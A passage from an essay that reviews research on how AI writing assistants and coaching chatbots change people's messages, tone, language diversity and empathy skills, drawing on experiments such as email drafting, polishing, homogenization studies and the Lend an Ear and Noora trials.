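| American writers | −0.53 | +4.90 |

One American who wrote without help told the boss, "I think we need to stick to our basics and revert changes." Another, who had the indirect draft, apologised for the inconvenience and asked whether it would be possible to reconsider.

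In a study by Sakai and colleagues, on average between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. People who keep that much of a draft end up with roughly its style, so the size of the change mostly reflects how far that style was from their own. A draft that clashes with the writer's culture would therefore change their writing more, which is a simpler explanation than Sakai and colleagues' conclusion that such drafts have more influence.

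The researchers also picked the most contrasting drafts they could find and translated them, so that both groups saw the same ones. A Japanese employee who asks a chatbot for help in Japanese would probably get a draft in a less foreign style. When the researchers tested three current models, the responses contained 10.5 indirect markers per 100 words for prompts in Japanese and 7.8 for prompts in English. The experiment therefore shows how readily people accept a draft in an unfamiliar style, but not how often assistants offer one.

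Some people resist. About a third of the Americans didn't call up both drafts, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. One person who used neither said that writing from their real feelings seemed more genuine. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who care about tone in their emails, and one of them always replaced the AI's "I hope this message finds you well" with their own greeting. But the emails in the experiment with Japanese and American employees had no consequences for the participants. An employee might edit more carefully if a real boss were going to read the email.

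### What polishing does to anger and distress

A message that someone asks an AI to polish already has the writer's own tone. Chen and Chen found that polishing can hide hostility, and they describe the effect as compressing a range. The term comes from audio engineering, where a compressor turns down the loud parts of a recording and leaves the quiet parts nearly alone, which reduces the difference between them.

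In one example, human raters scored two online comments 0.17 and 0.89 for hostility, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model trained to judge hostility gave them 0.33 and 0.93. After Llama-3.1-8B polished both comments, the same model gave them 0.04 and 0.01. The gap had almost disappeared, and the comment that was originally more hostile now scored slightly lower than the other.

Across the whole set of comments, polishing hid differences in hostility most when the originals were very hostile. Among milder comments, each extra point of hostility in the original added 0.59 points to the polished version's hostility score. Among the most hostile, it added only 0.06. After polishing, a reader could hardly tell an angry comment from a vicious one, though they could still tell a neutral comment from a slightly irritated one.

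Polishing made the rudest fifth of messages seem more polite by 0.70 standard deviations, and the most polite fifth by 0.22. Apparent distress rose across the whole scale, by 0.61 standard deviations for the calmest writers and 0.27 for the most distressed. If human readers respond as these models did, a friend would receive more messages that sound upset and find it harder to tell which ones warrant a phone call. Polishing preserved the strength of emotions such as anger or fear fairly well, and left irony and empathy almost unchanged.

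The model was mostly doing what users had asked. Swearing and repeated punctuation are common ways of showing anger, and the model removed swearing from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%. For each additional tenth of the words that a model changed, the text lost about 10% of the information about hostility and 8% of the information about politeness, but under 1% for irony and empathy. Asking for the writer's exact tone to be kept did not work reliably. The request had no effect on one model, and another kept the tone by changing almost nothing.

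### How recipients judge AI-assisted messages

Most experiments on recipients ask people to imagine getting a message, then tell some of them that the sender used AI. In two such studies with 399 people, *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* tested whether an AI label makes senders look bad or only makes their messages less informative. In the first study, participants read an apology or an accusation from a friend called John. They rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write like that, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers then calculated

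warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating).

If a warm person gets 8 and a cold person gets 2, the score is 0.8, and the message is good evidence that John is warm. If the score is 0.5, the message is not evidence either way.

Labelling the message as partly AI-written made the apology weaker evidence of warmth and the accusation weaker evidence of coldness. In the second study, the label lowered the warmth ratings of people who thanked or apologised, but not of people who bragged or blamed. So if Maya's sister knows that an assistant helped, she may give Maya less credit for an apology and less blame for an accusation.

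However, recipients usually don't know whether AI wrote a message. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to rate the sender of an email, such as a friend's thank-you note or a nanny's application. ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the researchers told one group that the sender had written every word, a second that AI had, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI. The ratings combined ten traits, including sincerity and thoughtfulness, on a scale where 0 is the overall average.

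| What participants knew | Average rating of the sender |
|---|---|
| The sender wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

The gap between known human and known AI authorship is very large (*d* = 1.69). Yet people who heard nothing about AI rated the sender as highly as people who believed the sender had written every word. Even those whom the researchers had alerted to the possibility gave it little weight. If their rating was an average of the "sender wrote it" and "AI wrote it" ratings, weighted by how likely they thought each was, then they put the chance of AI at

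(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94),

or about one in five. In the same survey, 46% of participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the past two weeks.

*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment, which Zhu and Molnar ran with 654 people seven months later, in mid-2025. It included a dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and produced the same pattern. People judged AI users less favourably because they thought those senders had put in less mental effort and that the text reflected their feelings less accurately. Molnar writes in The Conversation that even people who often use AI were no more suspicious of others' messages. Suspicion may have grown since mid-2025. The scenarios were also imaginary, and the AI had written the whole message, whereas many people only have it edit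 a few sentences.

These experiments support part of what the founding study found about suspicion. They randomly varied whether people knew that a sender had used AI, so they show that learning of it can lower people's opinion of the sender. The review *Human 2.0?* notes that studies of imagined messages tend to find this penalty, while studies of live chats also find benefits. These results are compatible because partners in the live chats didn't know which messages were smart replies.

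But this weakens the case for the benefits. If Maya's sister feels closer to her after a drafted apology but would be hurt to learn that an AI drafted it, her warmth is poor evidence that she accepts the practice. Senders risk losing that warmth if they admit to using AI and probably won't be caught if they don't, so the people with most reason to object are unlikely to find out.

### A prompt to think again

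An app can also influence a message without writing any of it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a test of a prompt that appeared when a Twitter user was about to post a reply the company's software had classified as offensive. The prompt displayed the reply and asked whether the user wanted to review it. The user could edit it, delete it or send it anyway. The experiment ran for six weeks in early 2021 with 219,052 users, half of whom never saw the prompt. Twitter funded it and employed the researchers.

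Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, deleted 9% and edited 22%. Many edits were cosmetic, such as replacing letters in a swear word with asterisks, and editing made only about 8% of all prompted replies less offensive. Users who got prompts sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than users who didn't, but they didn't send fewer replies in total.

The prompts also seem to have affected later posts. In the prompted group, 4.3% fewer users wrote a second reply offensive enough to trigger a prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote five. Katsaros and colleagues counted these replies as first written, so the drop doesn't just reflect users editing or deleting them after a prompt. Other people also responded offensively slightly less often, in 2.9% of answers to replies that had triggered a prompt, compared with 3.1% of answers to similar replies in the other group.

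This is early evidence that a prompt can change more than the message it interrupts. It is less clear whether the prompt changed a habit. Someone who deletes an insult gets no angry answer to it, so they have less reason to write another. Users may also have held back because they expected another prompt, which could appear at any time during the six weeks. The prompt's direct effect also faded with repetition, as users became more likely to send their reply unchanged.

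### After the suggestions stop

None of these experiments included a withdrawal test, so they can't show whether people write differently once the suggestions stop. The chats about rejected work lasted under seven minutes on average. The Japanese and American employees wrote their unaided email first and didn't write another unaided one afterward, and Sakai and colleagues say any lasting effect on unaided writing is unknown.

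Suppose Maya's assistant softens her messages for six months and then she cancels it. She might go straight back to being blunt, if suggestions change only the messages that contain them. The second smart-reply experiment fits this, since the words people typed themselves hardly changed, but a few minutes is little time to form a habit. She might stay gentler, because she has seen what gentler messages look like and how her sister answers them. Or she might have lost some of her own skill, as Vallor worries. Practice with feedback might prevent that, but she gets neither practice nor feedback from sending a draft she hasn't read.

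It is also unclear how much this applies to people who know each other well, because the participants chatted with strangers, wrote to imagined bosses or rated imagined friends. Maya's sister will keep answering her messages for months, and those answers might influence Maya more than the suggestions do.

A platform could test for lasting effects fairly easily. Twitter could have turned off the prompts for half of the prompted users after the sixth week, told them so, and counted their offensive replies for six more weeks.

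## Do assistants make people sound alike?

An assistant that makes Maya's messages gentler changes Maya. If it does the same to the messages of everyone else Maya knows, her sister hears less variety in how people talk to her. This is homogenization, in which people come to write, speak or act more alike. It matters most on the view that other people have a say in whether influence on a person's character is legitimate.

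### A shift in the average and a loss of variety

Suppose three people's messages score 2, 5 and 8 for politeness, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average is 5. The gaps between pairs of people are 3, 3 and 6, so the mean gap is 4. With an assistant, the same people score 6, 7 and 8. They are now more polite on average, with a score of 7, and also more alike, because the mean gap has fallen to 1.33.

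Either change can happen without the other. If the scores had risen to 4, 7 and 10, the average would also be 7, but the mean gap would still be 4. If they had moved to 4, 5 and 6, the mean gap would have shrunk to 1.33 with no change in the average. So to show homogenization, a study that finds AI users write more politely, or use a certain word more often, also has to compare the users with one another.

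The answer also depends on which people the researchers compare. In the 2026 email experiment, the direct draft moved Japanese employees towards the usual American style, which can narrow the gap between the two groups whether or not people within each group become more alike.

The mathematical model by Thejaswi and colleagues shows when a single style would take over. Suppose that the assistant's own style scores 8 and that everyone moves two-thirds of the way towards it. The person at 2 rises to 6, the person at 5 rises to 7, and the person at 8 stays put, which gives the numbers in the example. If *λ* is the share of the way that everyone moves, then in the long run

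new gap = (1 − *λ*) × old gap.

Differences disappear completely only if *λ* is 1. If *λ* is lower, people become more alike but remain distinct. If the assistants are personalised, and *ρ* measures how far each one learns from its own user instead of from everybody, the gap is multiplied by (1 − *λ*) / (1 − *ρλ*). With *λ* at two-thirds and *ρ* at one-half, the mean gap in the example would fall to 2 instead of 1.33.

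The model assumes that each person's preferred style stays fixed, which is doubtful because coaching may change what people prefer. If people began each year preferring the style they had ended the last one with, the mean gap would fall from 4 to 1.33, then to 0.44, then to 0.15. Thejaswi and colleagues haven't fitted their model to data, so we can't use it to estimate how fast any of this happens.

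### How to measure variety in real text

Real messages don't come with politeness scores, but software can score each text on something it can count, such as the complexity of the writing. We can then calculate the variance of these scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. In the example with three people, the variance falls from 6 to 0.67.

Another method compares texts in pairs. Software turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. The similarity of two lists *a* and *b* is usually the cosine of the angle between them,

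cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For a toy version, count only the words "sorry" and "please". If Maya uses them 2 times and 1 time, and her sister 1 time and 2 times, the similarity is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. Researchers average this over all pairs of writers, and a higher average means less variety. However, an embedding usually mixes what people say with how they say it. A blunt and a gentle refusal of the same loan may count as similar because both are about a loan.

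A third method is to train a program to recognise individual writers, then check whether it can still recognise them after an assistant has rewritten their texts.

### Writing

The largest body of evidence comes from Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. They tracked the monthly variance of writing complexity in about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance trended downwards in all three, though it had already been falling in the abstracts. The share of AI-written text also helped predict later changes in variance for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles.

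Many other things changed online in those years, so the timing can't establish the cause. The prediction for Reddit is also fragile, because it used the previous 20 months of AI use, which is a lot for a series only 83 months long.

Sourati and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled test. They had three models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro, polish stories and abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT. Where the change was statistically significant, the variance in complexity fell by 21% to 50%, while the meaning stayed nearly the same. The exception was when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, which increased the variance by 23%.

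Rewriting also blurred signs of who the writers were. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess traits such as personality, age and empathy from people's texts, and scored the guesses from 0 to 1. For personality, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.60 after rewriting, where guessing at random would get 0.51. The errors leaned in particular directions. Rewritten texts tended to make their authors seem older, more agreeable and less empathetic. (In Chen and Chen's tests, polishing barely changed how empathetic a message seemed, so the result for empathy may depend on how researchers measure it.)

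These tests used texts that models had entirely rewritten. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) instead studied people who wrote for themselves with an autocomplete tool. In English, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and the others got none.

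About half of the text in the Indians' essays came from the AI, compared with 42% in the Americans'. Writers from the same country wrote more alike when they had suggestions, and the Indians also wrote more like the Americans. Some Indians described their own food and festivals as a Western visitor might. The suggestions help explain this, since the model often proposed pizza or sushi as the favourite food and Christmas as the festival. But it switched to Indian suggestions once a writer had supplied some Indian context, so people who started with a clear idea of their own could steer its suggestions.

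The task closest to social coaching is the email to the boss. The most common suggestions for it were stock phrases with no obvious Western slant, such as the end of "I hope this email finds you well". These could still make emails more alike, but the clearest examples of lost culture come from essays about food and festivals.

Whether an assistant makes people's writing more alike seems to depend a good deal on how much they let it write. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly, for information or criticism, or not at all. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the light users' essays were as scattered as those of people without a chatbot. The heavy users' essays clustered in an area that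 none of the unaided essays occupied. Heavy users also said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote unaided.

Abdulhai and colleagues assigned the chatbot at random, but people chose how heavily to use it. Those who let it write most of the essay may have already cared less about the question, and might have written more similar essays even without it.

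The same researchers also had three newer models revise 86 student essays from 2021, using comments a human expert had written at the time. When the students revised their own essays, they changed the meaning only slightly and in many directions. The models changed it more, and mostly in the same direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edited essays were also less diverse. This is a separate finding, because a shift in the average doesn't by itself reduce variety, just as adding 2 to each of the three politeness scores doesn't change the gaps between them.

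Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested whether a program can still tell who wrote a text. They trained it on each author's original writing, then gave it new texts by the same authors, before and after a small open model had rewritten them to be clearer and more professional. The loss is

accuracy on originals − accuracy on rewritten texts.

| Texts | Authors identified before rewriting | After rewriting | By chance |
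|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 81.5% | 15.0% | 2% |
| Workplace emails | 71.3% | 18.8% | 5% |
| News articles | 71.0% | 70.0% | 4% |

Commercial models from OpenAI and Google had similar effects on the blogs and emails. Correcting only the grammar removed much less of the author's voice, but asking the model to keep that voice didn't prevent most of the loss. The news articles were an exception because each journalist covered a particular subject, so the author could be identified regardless of style.

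Low accuracy alone doesn't show that people have come to write alike. The program had only their unaided writing for comparison, so it would also fail if the assistant had changed everyone's style but left the styles just as distinct. Malik and Awan checked for this and found that the rewritten texts had become harder to tell apart. But some differences survived. With 20 bloggers to choose from, the program identified about half of them from several rewritten texts each, far above the 5% expected by chance.

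Malik and Awan note that they tested recognition by computers, not by people. Maya's sister would probably recognise a message about the car by its topic, as the program recognised the journalists. She might have more trouble with "Thinking of you today", which has little besides its style to identify the writer.

### Speech

When people write with AI, they can send words they would never have chosen, so the text is weak evidence of their own habits. Unscripted speech is better evidence because speakers have to find the words themselves.

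In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) first found that words ChatGPT favours became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. But academics often read from notes, which ChatGPT may have helped to write, so the researchers turned to podcasts. In a later version of the study, they analysed 824,634 episodes that software had classified as unscripted conversation.

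The best-known of these words is "delve". To estimate how common it would have been without ChatGPT, Yakura and colleagues used a method called synthetic control. They took words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and found a weighted mixture of them whose popularity had risen and fallen with that of "delve" before November 2022. They then assumed that "delve" would have gone on following this mixture, so that

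effect of ChatGPT = actual use of "delve" − use predicted by the mixture.

Suppose the mixture predicts that 5% of episodes in some month will contain "delve", and 7% do. The estimated effect is 2 percentage points, or a rise of 40%. To judge whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the procedure with words that ChatGPT should not have affected. Few of these words showed gaps as large relative to the mixture's earlier prediction errors.

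In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than predicted between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (about December 2023 to May 2024). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, with none in sports podcasts. By early 2026, "delve" was less common than predicted in all of these except sports, for which the researchers give no later figure. Newer models use it less, and many people had learned to associate it with AI and may have started to avoid it. Other words that AI models favour, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common than predicted.

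Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, reached a more cautious conclusion from a smaller collection. They analysed 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. As a group, twenty words associated with AI became roughly 23% more common, while their synonyms barely changed in frequency. The rise in "delve" was not statistically significant, and "realm", another word supposedly typical of AI, became less common.

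The two studies disagree less about "delve" than it seems. Anderson and colleagues found that use of the word rose by 47%, close to the 44% in the larger study. But the count rose from roughly 30 uses to 50, too few to rule out chance.

The studies disagree more about the cause. Anderson and colleagues say they have no estimate of what would have happened without AI. Some of these words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT, and "align" may have risen because people were discussing how to align AI with human values. Synthetic control provides this estimate, but it is valid only if nothing else made the use of "delve" diverge from the mixture of comparison words after November 2022. Yakura and colleagues tested earlier dates as if ChatGPT had come out then and found no comparable rise in the words ChatGPT uses especially often, which makes an existing trend a less likely explanation.

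They also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary. This is a withdrawal test, though a very short one. People pick up words from human partners to a similar extent.

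The experiment and the podcast studies make it likely that chatbots have changed some of the words people say. They don't show that people sound more alike, because neither podcast study measured the differences between speakers. If only a few speakers used to say "delve" and more do now, speakers could have become either more or less alike in their use of the word.

### Conduct

In August 2026, news reports suggested that dealing with AI makes people behave more like machines. A University of Birmingham press release, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, describes this as something researchers "found". Their idea, which they call "robotoid humanness", is that people unconsciously mirror whoever they deal with, so someone who often talks to customer-service robots may drop their quirks and adopt the robots' manner.

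But the paper is entirely theoretical, as Nield (2026) makes clear in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*. The idea is plausible, since people in the picture game copied a chatbot's words without noticing, but copying "mug" is a much smaller change than becoming less spontaneous with one's friends. Researchers could test the idea by having some people deal with a service robot and others with a human clerk for several weeks, then recording how both groups talk to a stranger.

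Some evidence suggests that people adapt to machines while using them. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* cites research in which people softened their accents when speaking to voice assistants. That doesn't show that they also soften their accents when speaking to other people.

### Wording and approach

*The Homogenizing Effect* draws the most worrying conclusion from this research, that AI may narrow people's perspectives and ways of reasoning as well as their language. Models learn to predict likely text, so they favour common phrases and ideas over rare ones. Their training data mainly reflects the norms of wealthier, English-speaking people, so users would be converging on that group's habits rather than on a neutral middle. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* describes the published version as an opinion paper.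 The paper brings together many studies, but its claim about thought goes further than most of them do.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, argues that people can converge in wording without converging in ideas. He tested this with computer code, where the two are easier to tell apart. His data were 61,565 entries to contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to solve the same data problem. He measured similarity in the entries' literal text and in an embedding designed to capture what the code was meant to do.

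After ChatGPT's release, entries to the same machine-learning contest became more alike in their text, but Burtch found no such trend in their approach. The convergence was strongest in routine details such as variable names. For example, programmers have to pick an arbitrary number to make their results repeatable, and many choose 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 92% of the entries that set such a number chose it. The choice of machine-learning method, which matters much more for winning than these details, didn't converge.

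Burtch's explanation is that people remain varied in the choices they make themselves and converge in those they leave to the AI. Suppose Maya's sister asks her for a loan, and Maya tells an assistant, "Tell her I can't lend her the money, but I'll help her make a budget." Maya has decided on the approach and left only the wording to the assistant. If she instead asks, "What should I say to my sister?", the assistant may also choose whether to refuse the loan. Burtch expects more convergence when people delegate the approach as well.

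That makes code a poor guide to advice about relationships. Contestants win by finding something their rivals have missed, so they have a strong reason to make the important choices themselves. Someone upset after a quarrel has no such reason, and may be asking because they don't know what to do. Even on Kaggle, approaches were slightly more similar in contests with more AI-written code by one of Burtch's two measures, though the link was weaker than for wording.

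The essays about money also suggest that the way people approach a question can converge. Heavy users were about 69% more likely than people without a chatbot to take neither side, based on a model's classification of the essays. If an assistant drew people towards the middle in the same way during family arguments, it would change what they say to each other as well as how they phrase it.

### From essays to apologies

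Very little of this evidence comes from messages to someone the writer knows. Agarwal and colleagues included one email to a boss among four tasks, and Malik and Awan used a collection of real workplace emails. Everything else comes from stories, news, abstracts, essays, code and podcasts. The evidence is fairly strong that heavy AI rewriting makes people's written style more alike, and this probably extends to personal messages, since the blogs in Malik and Awan's test were informal and personal. The claim that people have begun to apologise, argue or comfort each other in more similar ways is still an inference from other kinds of text. Coaching may also work differently from rewriting. In an experiment called Lend an Ear, AI coaching didn't make the ways people offered support more alike.

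Researchers could test approach directly. They could describe the same quarrel to 200 people, let half of them consult an assistant, and sort what each person decides to do into categories such as apologising, refusing, waiting or making a joke. A simple measure of uniformity is the chance that two people picked at random from the same group chose the same approach. If a group splits evenly between four approaches, this chance is about 25%. If 70% apologise and 10% choose each of the others, it is

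0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52,

or about 52%, even if no two of the apologies share a sentence.

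## Does practice with an AI coach leave a lasting skill?

If Maya rehearses a quarrel with a chatbot that plays her sister, she may get better only at quarrelling with chatbots. On the character view, coaching should be judged by what she can do herself, so we need evidence that the skill transfers to real people and lasts after she stops practising. Most trials have tested only part of this, often just whether people do better a few minutes later with another simulated partner.

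### Twenty minutes of coaching

In the Lend an Ear trial, reported in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 American adults offered support to GPT-4o, which played people in trouble. These people had lost a job, missed a promotion, felt undervalued at work, or had a parent who had cancer or had just died. Each participant had three text conversations of about four minutes each, with a different simulated partner each time.

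Participants were randomly assigned to four groups, none of which had help during a conversation. Between conversations, the first group got no help either. The second watched two videos, a minute and a half in total, in which a communication trainer gave general advice. The third got comments from an AI coach that had read the conversation and could answer questions about it. The fourth got both the videos and the coach.

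A model then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on six behaviours. Three tend to make people feel heard: inviting them to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing that one has understood. The other three are giving advice nobody asked for, dismissing feelings and turning the conversation to oneself. The overall score is the sum of the three good ratings minus the sum of the three bad ones, so it ranges from −12 to 12.

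People's scores vary from one conversation to the next for no particular reason. To separate real improvement from this noise, Kumar and colleagues calculated for each person

(average of conversations 2 and 3 − conversation 1) / standard error of that difference.

They counted someone as reliably improved if the result was at least 1.96, which noise alone would produce in about 2.5% of people.

| Help between conversations | Reliably improved | Reliably declined | Average gain, in standard deviations |
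|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 1.6% | – |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0.55 |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% | 0.98 |
| Both | 26.3% | 0.4% | 1.26 |

The group that practiced without help did about as well as expected from noise alone, so practice taught them little or nothing. The AI coach had a large average effect, nearly 3 points on the overall score. Most people it coached still missed the threshold for reliable improvement, because scores are so noisy that one person needs a very big gain to pass it.

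The coach improved all six behaviours. Compared with no help, people invited their partner to say more (by 0.59 standard deviations), acknowledged feelings more (0.47) and showed more understanding (0.46). They also gave less unwanted advice (0.57), dismissed feelings less (0.43) and talked less about themselves (0.22). The videos had weaker effects on most of these behaviours, but reduced unwanted advice by 0.56, about as much as the coach did. This suggests that people can learn to hold back advice from a general warning, but seem to need comments on their own messages to learn what to say instead.

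The main weakness of the trial is that GPT-4o played the partners, coached the participants and scored the results. It used the same framework of six behaviours for coaching and scoring, so participants were coached in what would raise their scores. To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 other people to read pairs of conversations and pick the one that would make someone feel more heard. These readers picked the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores were one point apart, 73% at five points and 93% at ten.

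So the scores do track something that human readers value, but how much of the coaching effect readers would notice is less clear. Kumar and colleagues say that after an average gain from the coach, an observer would prefer the later conversation about two-thirds of the time. Their own statistical model of the readers' choices implies about 58%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The readers were also onlookers, and someone actually in the conversation, such as a person whose father has just died, may judge differently.

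The trial took about twenty minutes, and the conversation partners were strangers or colleagues with no shared past. Kumar and colleagues didn't study support between close friends, romantic partners or relatives. "It sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed" may comfort a stranger, but Maya's sister might find it strange to hear from Maya.

### Feeling empathy and showing it

Before the conversations, participants filled in questionnaires about how empathetic they are, but their answers explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores. They also misjudged their own performance. Afterward, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the model rated 9% as having done so effectively. For encouraging the partner to say more, the figures were 74% and 18%.

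Kumar and colleagues conclude that many people feel empathy but lack the means to express it. That would be good news for coaching, since Maya may already care about her sister and need only the words. But the questionnaires rely on self-report. If people judge how much they care as badly as they judge their own conversations, the mismatch between the empathy they report and the empathy they express may partly reflect poor self-knowledge.

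The finding also limits what we can conclude the coaching changed. Kumar and colleagues say they tried to teach people to convey empathy, without trying to make them feel more of it. In Maya's story, this corresponds to a change in messages that might become a habit.

### Did coached people sound alike?

A coach that teaches everyone the same six things could easily make them all talk the same way. To test this, Kumar and colleagues compared each message with those that other people in the same group had written to the same partner at the same stage. They defined its novelty as

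1 − highest cosine similarity to any of those messages,

so a message that closely resembles someone else's scores near 0. Typical scores were between 0.40 and 0.44 in every group. By the last conversation, novelty was 0.011 lower with the AI coach than with no help, a difference that could be chance. It was 0.024 lower in the group that also watched the videos, which is small but statistically significant. For comparison, when four AI models played the supporter, their average novelty was only about 0.18 to 0.20.

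Other checks supported the same conclusion. In about a quarter of coached conversations, people reused a three-word string from the coach's examples, such as "tell me more", but they almost never copied a whole recommended phrase. A common AI pattern of sympathy followed by advice or paraphrase didn't become more frequent with coaching. A program that detects AI writing flagged 6% of the texts it checked from the coached group and 14% from the group without help.

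This is reassuring about a single session. I'm less sure about a year of coaching, because the best human conversations in the trial were already more alike. The top tenth for quality had an average novelty of 0.35 to 0.38, compared with 0.44 for random conversations. If doing well by this standard means using a narrower set of moves, the conversations of people who keep improving may slowly become more alike, even if they never borrow a phrase from the coach.

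### Conversations with real people

The best evidence of transfer comes from Noora, Stanford's empathy chatbot for autistic people. It makes a remark, such as a complaint about a stressful job. The user decides whether the remark is positive, negative or neutral and then replies. Noora shows confetti to reward the reply or suggests a better one. The developers wrote the remarks in advance, and people checked them.

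*Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) describes two studies. One was a randomised trial with 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35, all of whom had some difficulty with empathetic replies. Half used the chatbot, Noora, for four weeks while the others waited. Those using Noora were asked to complete ten exchanges a day, five days a week, or 200 in all (Stanford University, 2025). Before and after the four weeks, the researchers filmed each participant talking with a person for 20 minutes, and independent raters scored the films. The share of appropriate empathetic replies rose from about 17% to 51% in the Noora group and hardly changed in the group that waited.

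The other study followed three autistic interns aged 19 to 22 at a hospital. They started using Noora at different times, so if each improved after starting, an event that affected all three was unlikely to be the cause. In ordinary conversation, job coaches made remarks such as that they had made a mistake or felt overwhelmed, and noted how the interns answered. One intern responded with empathy about half the time before using Noora and 75% to 100% of the time afterwards. Another rose from about 29% to consistently high scores. The third improved markedly once he could speak his replies to Noora instead of typing them, and reached 90%.

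A sceptic would want results like these, because the participants were talking to people without a chatbot's help. But the groups were tiny, and the trial compared using Noora with waiting to use it, so it can't show whether a human teacher would have done better. Noora also teaches one narrow skill, replying to a single emotional remark, and the tests measured that skill. People also disagree about whether these replies should be the standard, which is part of the dispute over whose norms a coach teaches.

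*Comparing Automated and Human-Led Social Skills Training in Healthy Adults* (Honda, Morimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for automated training, from a trial that did include human trainers. The trial assigned 45 people to four weekly half-hour sessions with a human trainer, the same schedule with an automated system, or no training. Raters who didn't know which group each person was in then judged everyone in role-plays. The facial expressions of people with a human trainer improved by 0.47 points on average, compared with 0.09 in the untrained group. The automated training had no significant effect on any measure, and the groups did not differ in how they rated their own anxiety and social functioning.

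Automated training could still be useful despite this result. A trial with 15 people in each group would miss even a large effect (*d* = 0.8) more than four times in ten. Healthy adults also have less to gain than people selected for their difficulty with a skill. Still, the contrast with Lend an Ear is a warning, because much of what Maya's sister reacts to at dinner is Maya's facial expression, which practice by text doesn't train.

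Other studies measure only whether people feel more capable. In *Training Empathetic Communication Skills in Medical Students With a Role-Prompted GPT-4o Chatbot* (Müller, 2026), 162 students in Berlin each talked to a patient simulated by GPT-4o, for example to tell a heavy smoker that he had lung cancer, and then got a grade and written comments from the model. Their rating of how prepared they felt for such a conversation rose from 5.9 to 6.8 on a scale from 0 to 10 (*d* = 0.58).

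The study had no comparison group, and nobody observed the students with a patient. The students also rated themselves again just after a chatbot had given them an average grade of 83%, which would encourage most people. Since the participants in Lend an Ear had so little idea how well they were doing, the students' increased confidence is weak evidence that their skills improved.

### Why practice needs feedback

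Confidence and skill can even move in opposite directions. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested a training system called CARE on 94 novice counsellors. Each counselled one simulated patient for ten minutes, practised with a second for twenty, and took a ten-minute test with a third. A random half got AI feedback during the practice. The feedback marked what was good or weak in messages they had already sent, explained why, and offered an alternative. Software measured how often each counsellor used certain skills well.

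| Change from first to last conversation, in percentage points | Practice only | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Messages showing strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 (could be chance) |
| Messages reflecting back what the patient said | +1.4 (could be chance) | +3.7 |
| Messages asking good questions | +2.4 (could be chance) | +6.6 |
| Messages with poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 (could be chance) |

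The two groups' changes in empathy differed by 15 percentage points (*d* = 0.72). The counsellors who practised without feedback became more confident in their listening skills (*d* = 0.44), even though their empathy fell.

Practice without feedback taught the counsellors only to make fewer poor suggestions. Louie and colleagues have a convincing explanation. They had instructed the simulated patients to resist advice, so counsellors who kept offering it made no progress. But the patients responded no differently to an empathetic message than to a cold one, so their reactions taught the counsellors nothing about empathy. After the test, 48% of those without feedback said they had used suggestions well, compared with 14% of those with it. Many still saw their job as finding a solution.

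Some of the fall in empathy may have come from the last patient, who revealed less emotion than the earlier ones and so gave counsellors less to respond to. But both groups met the same patients in the same order, so this doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

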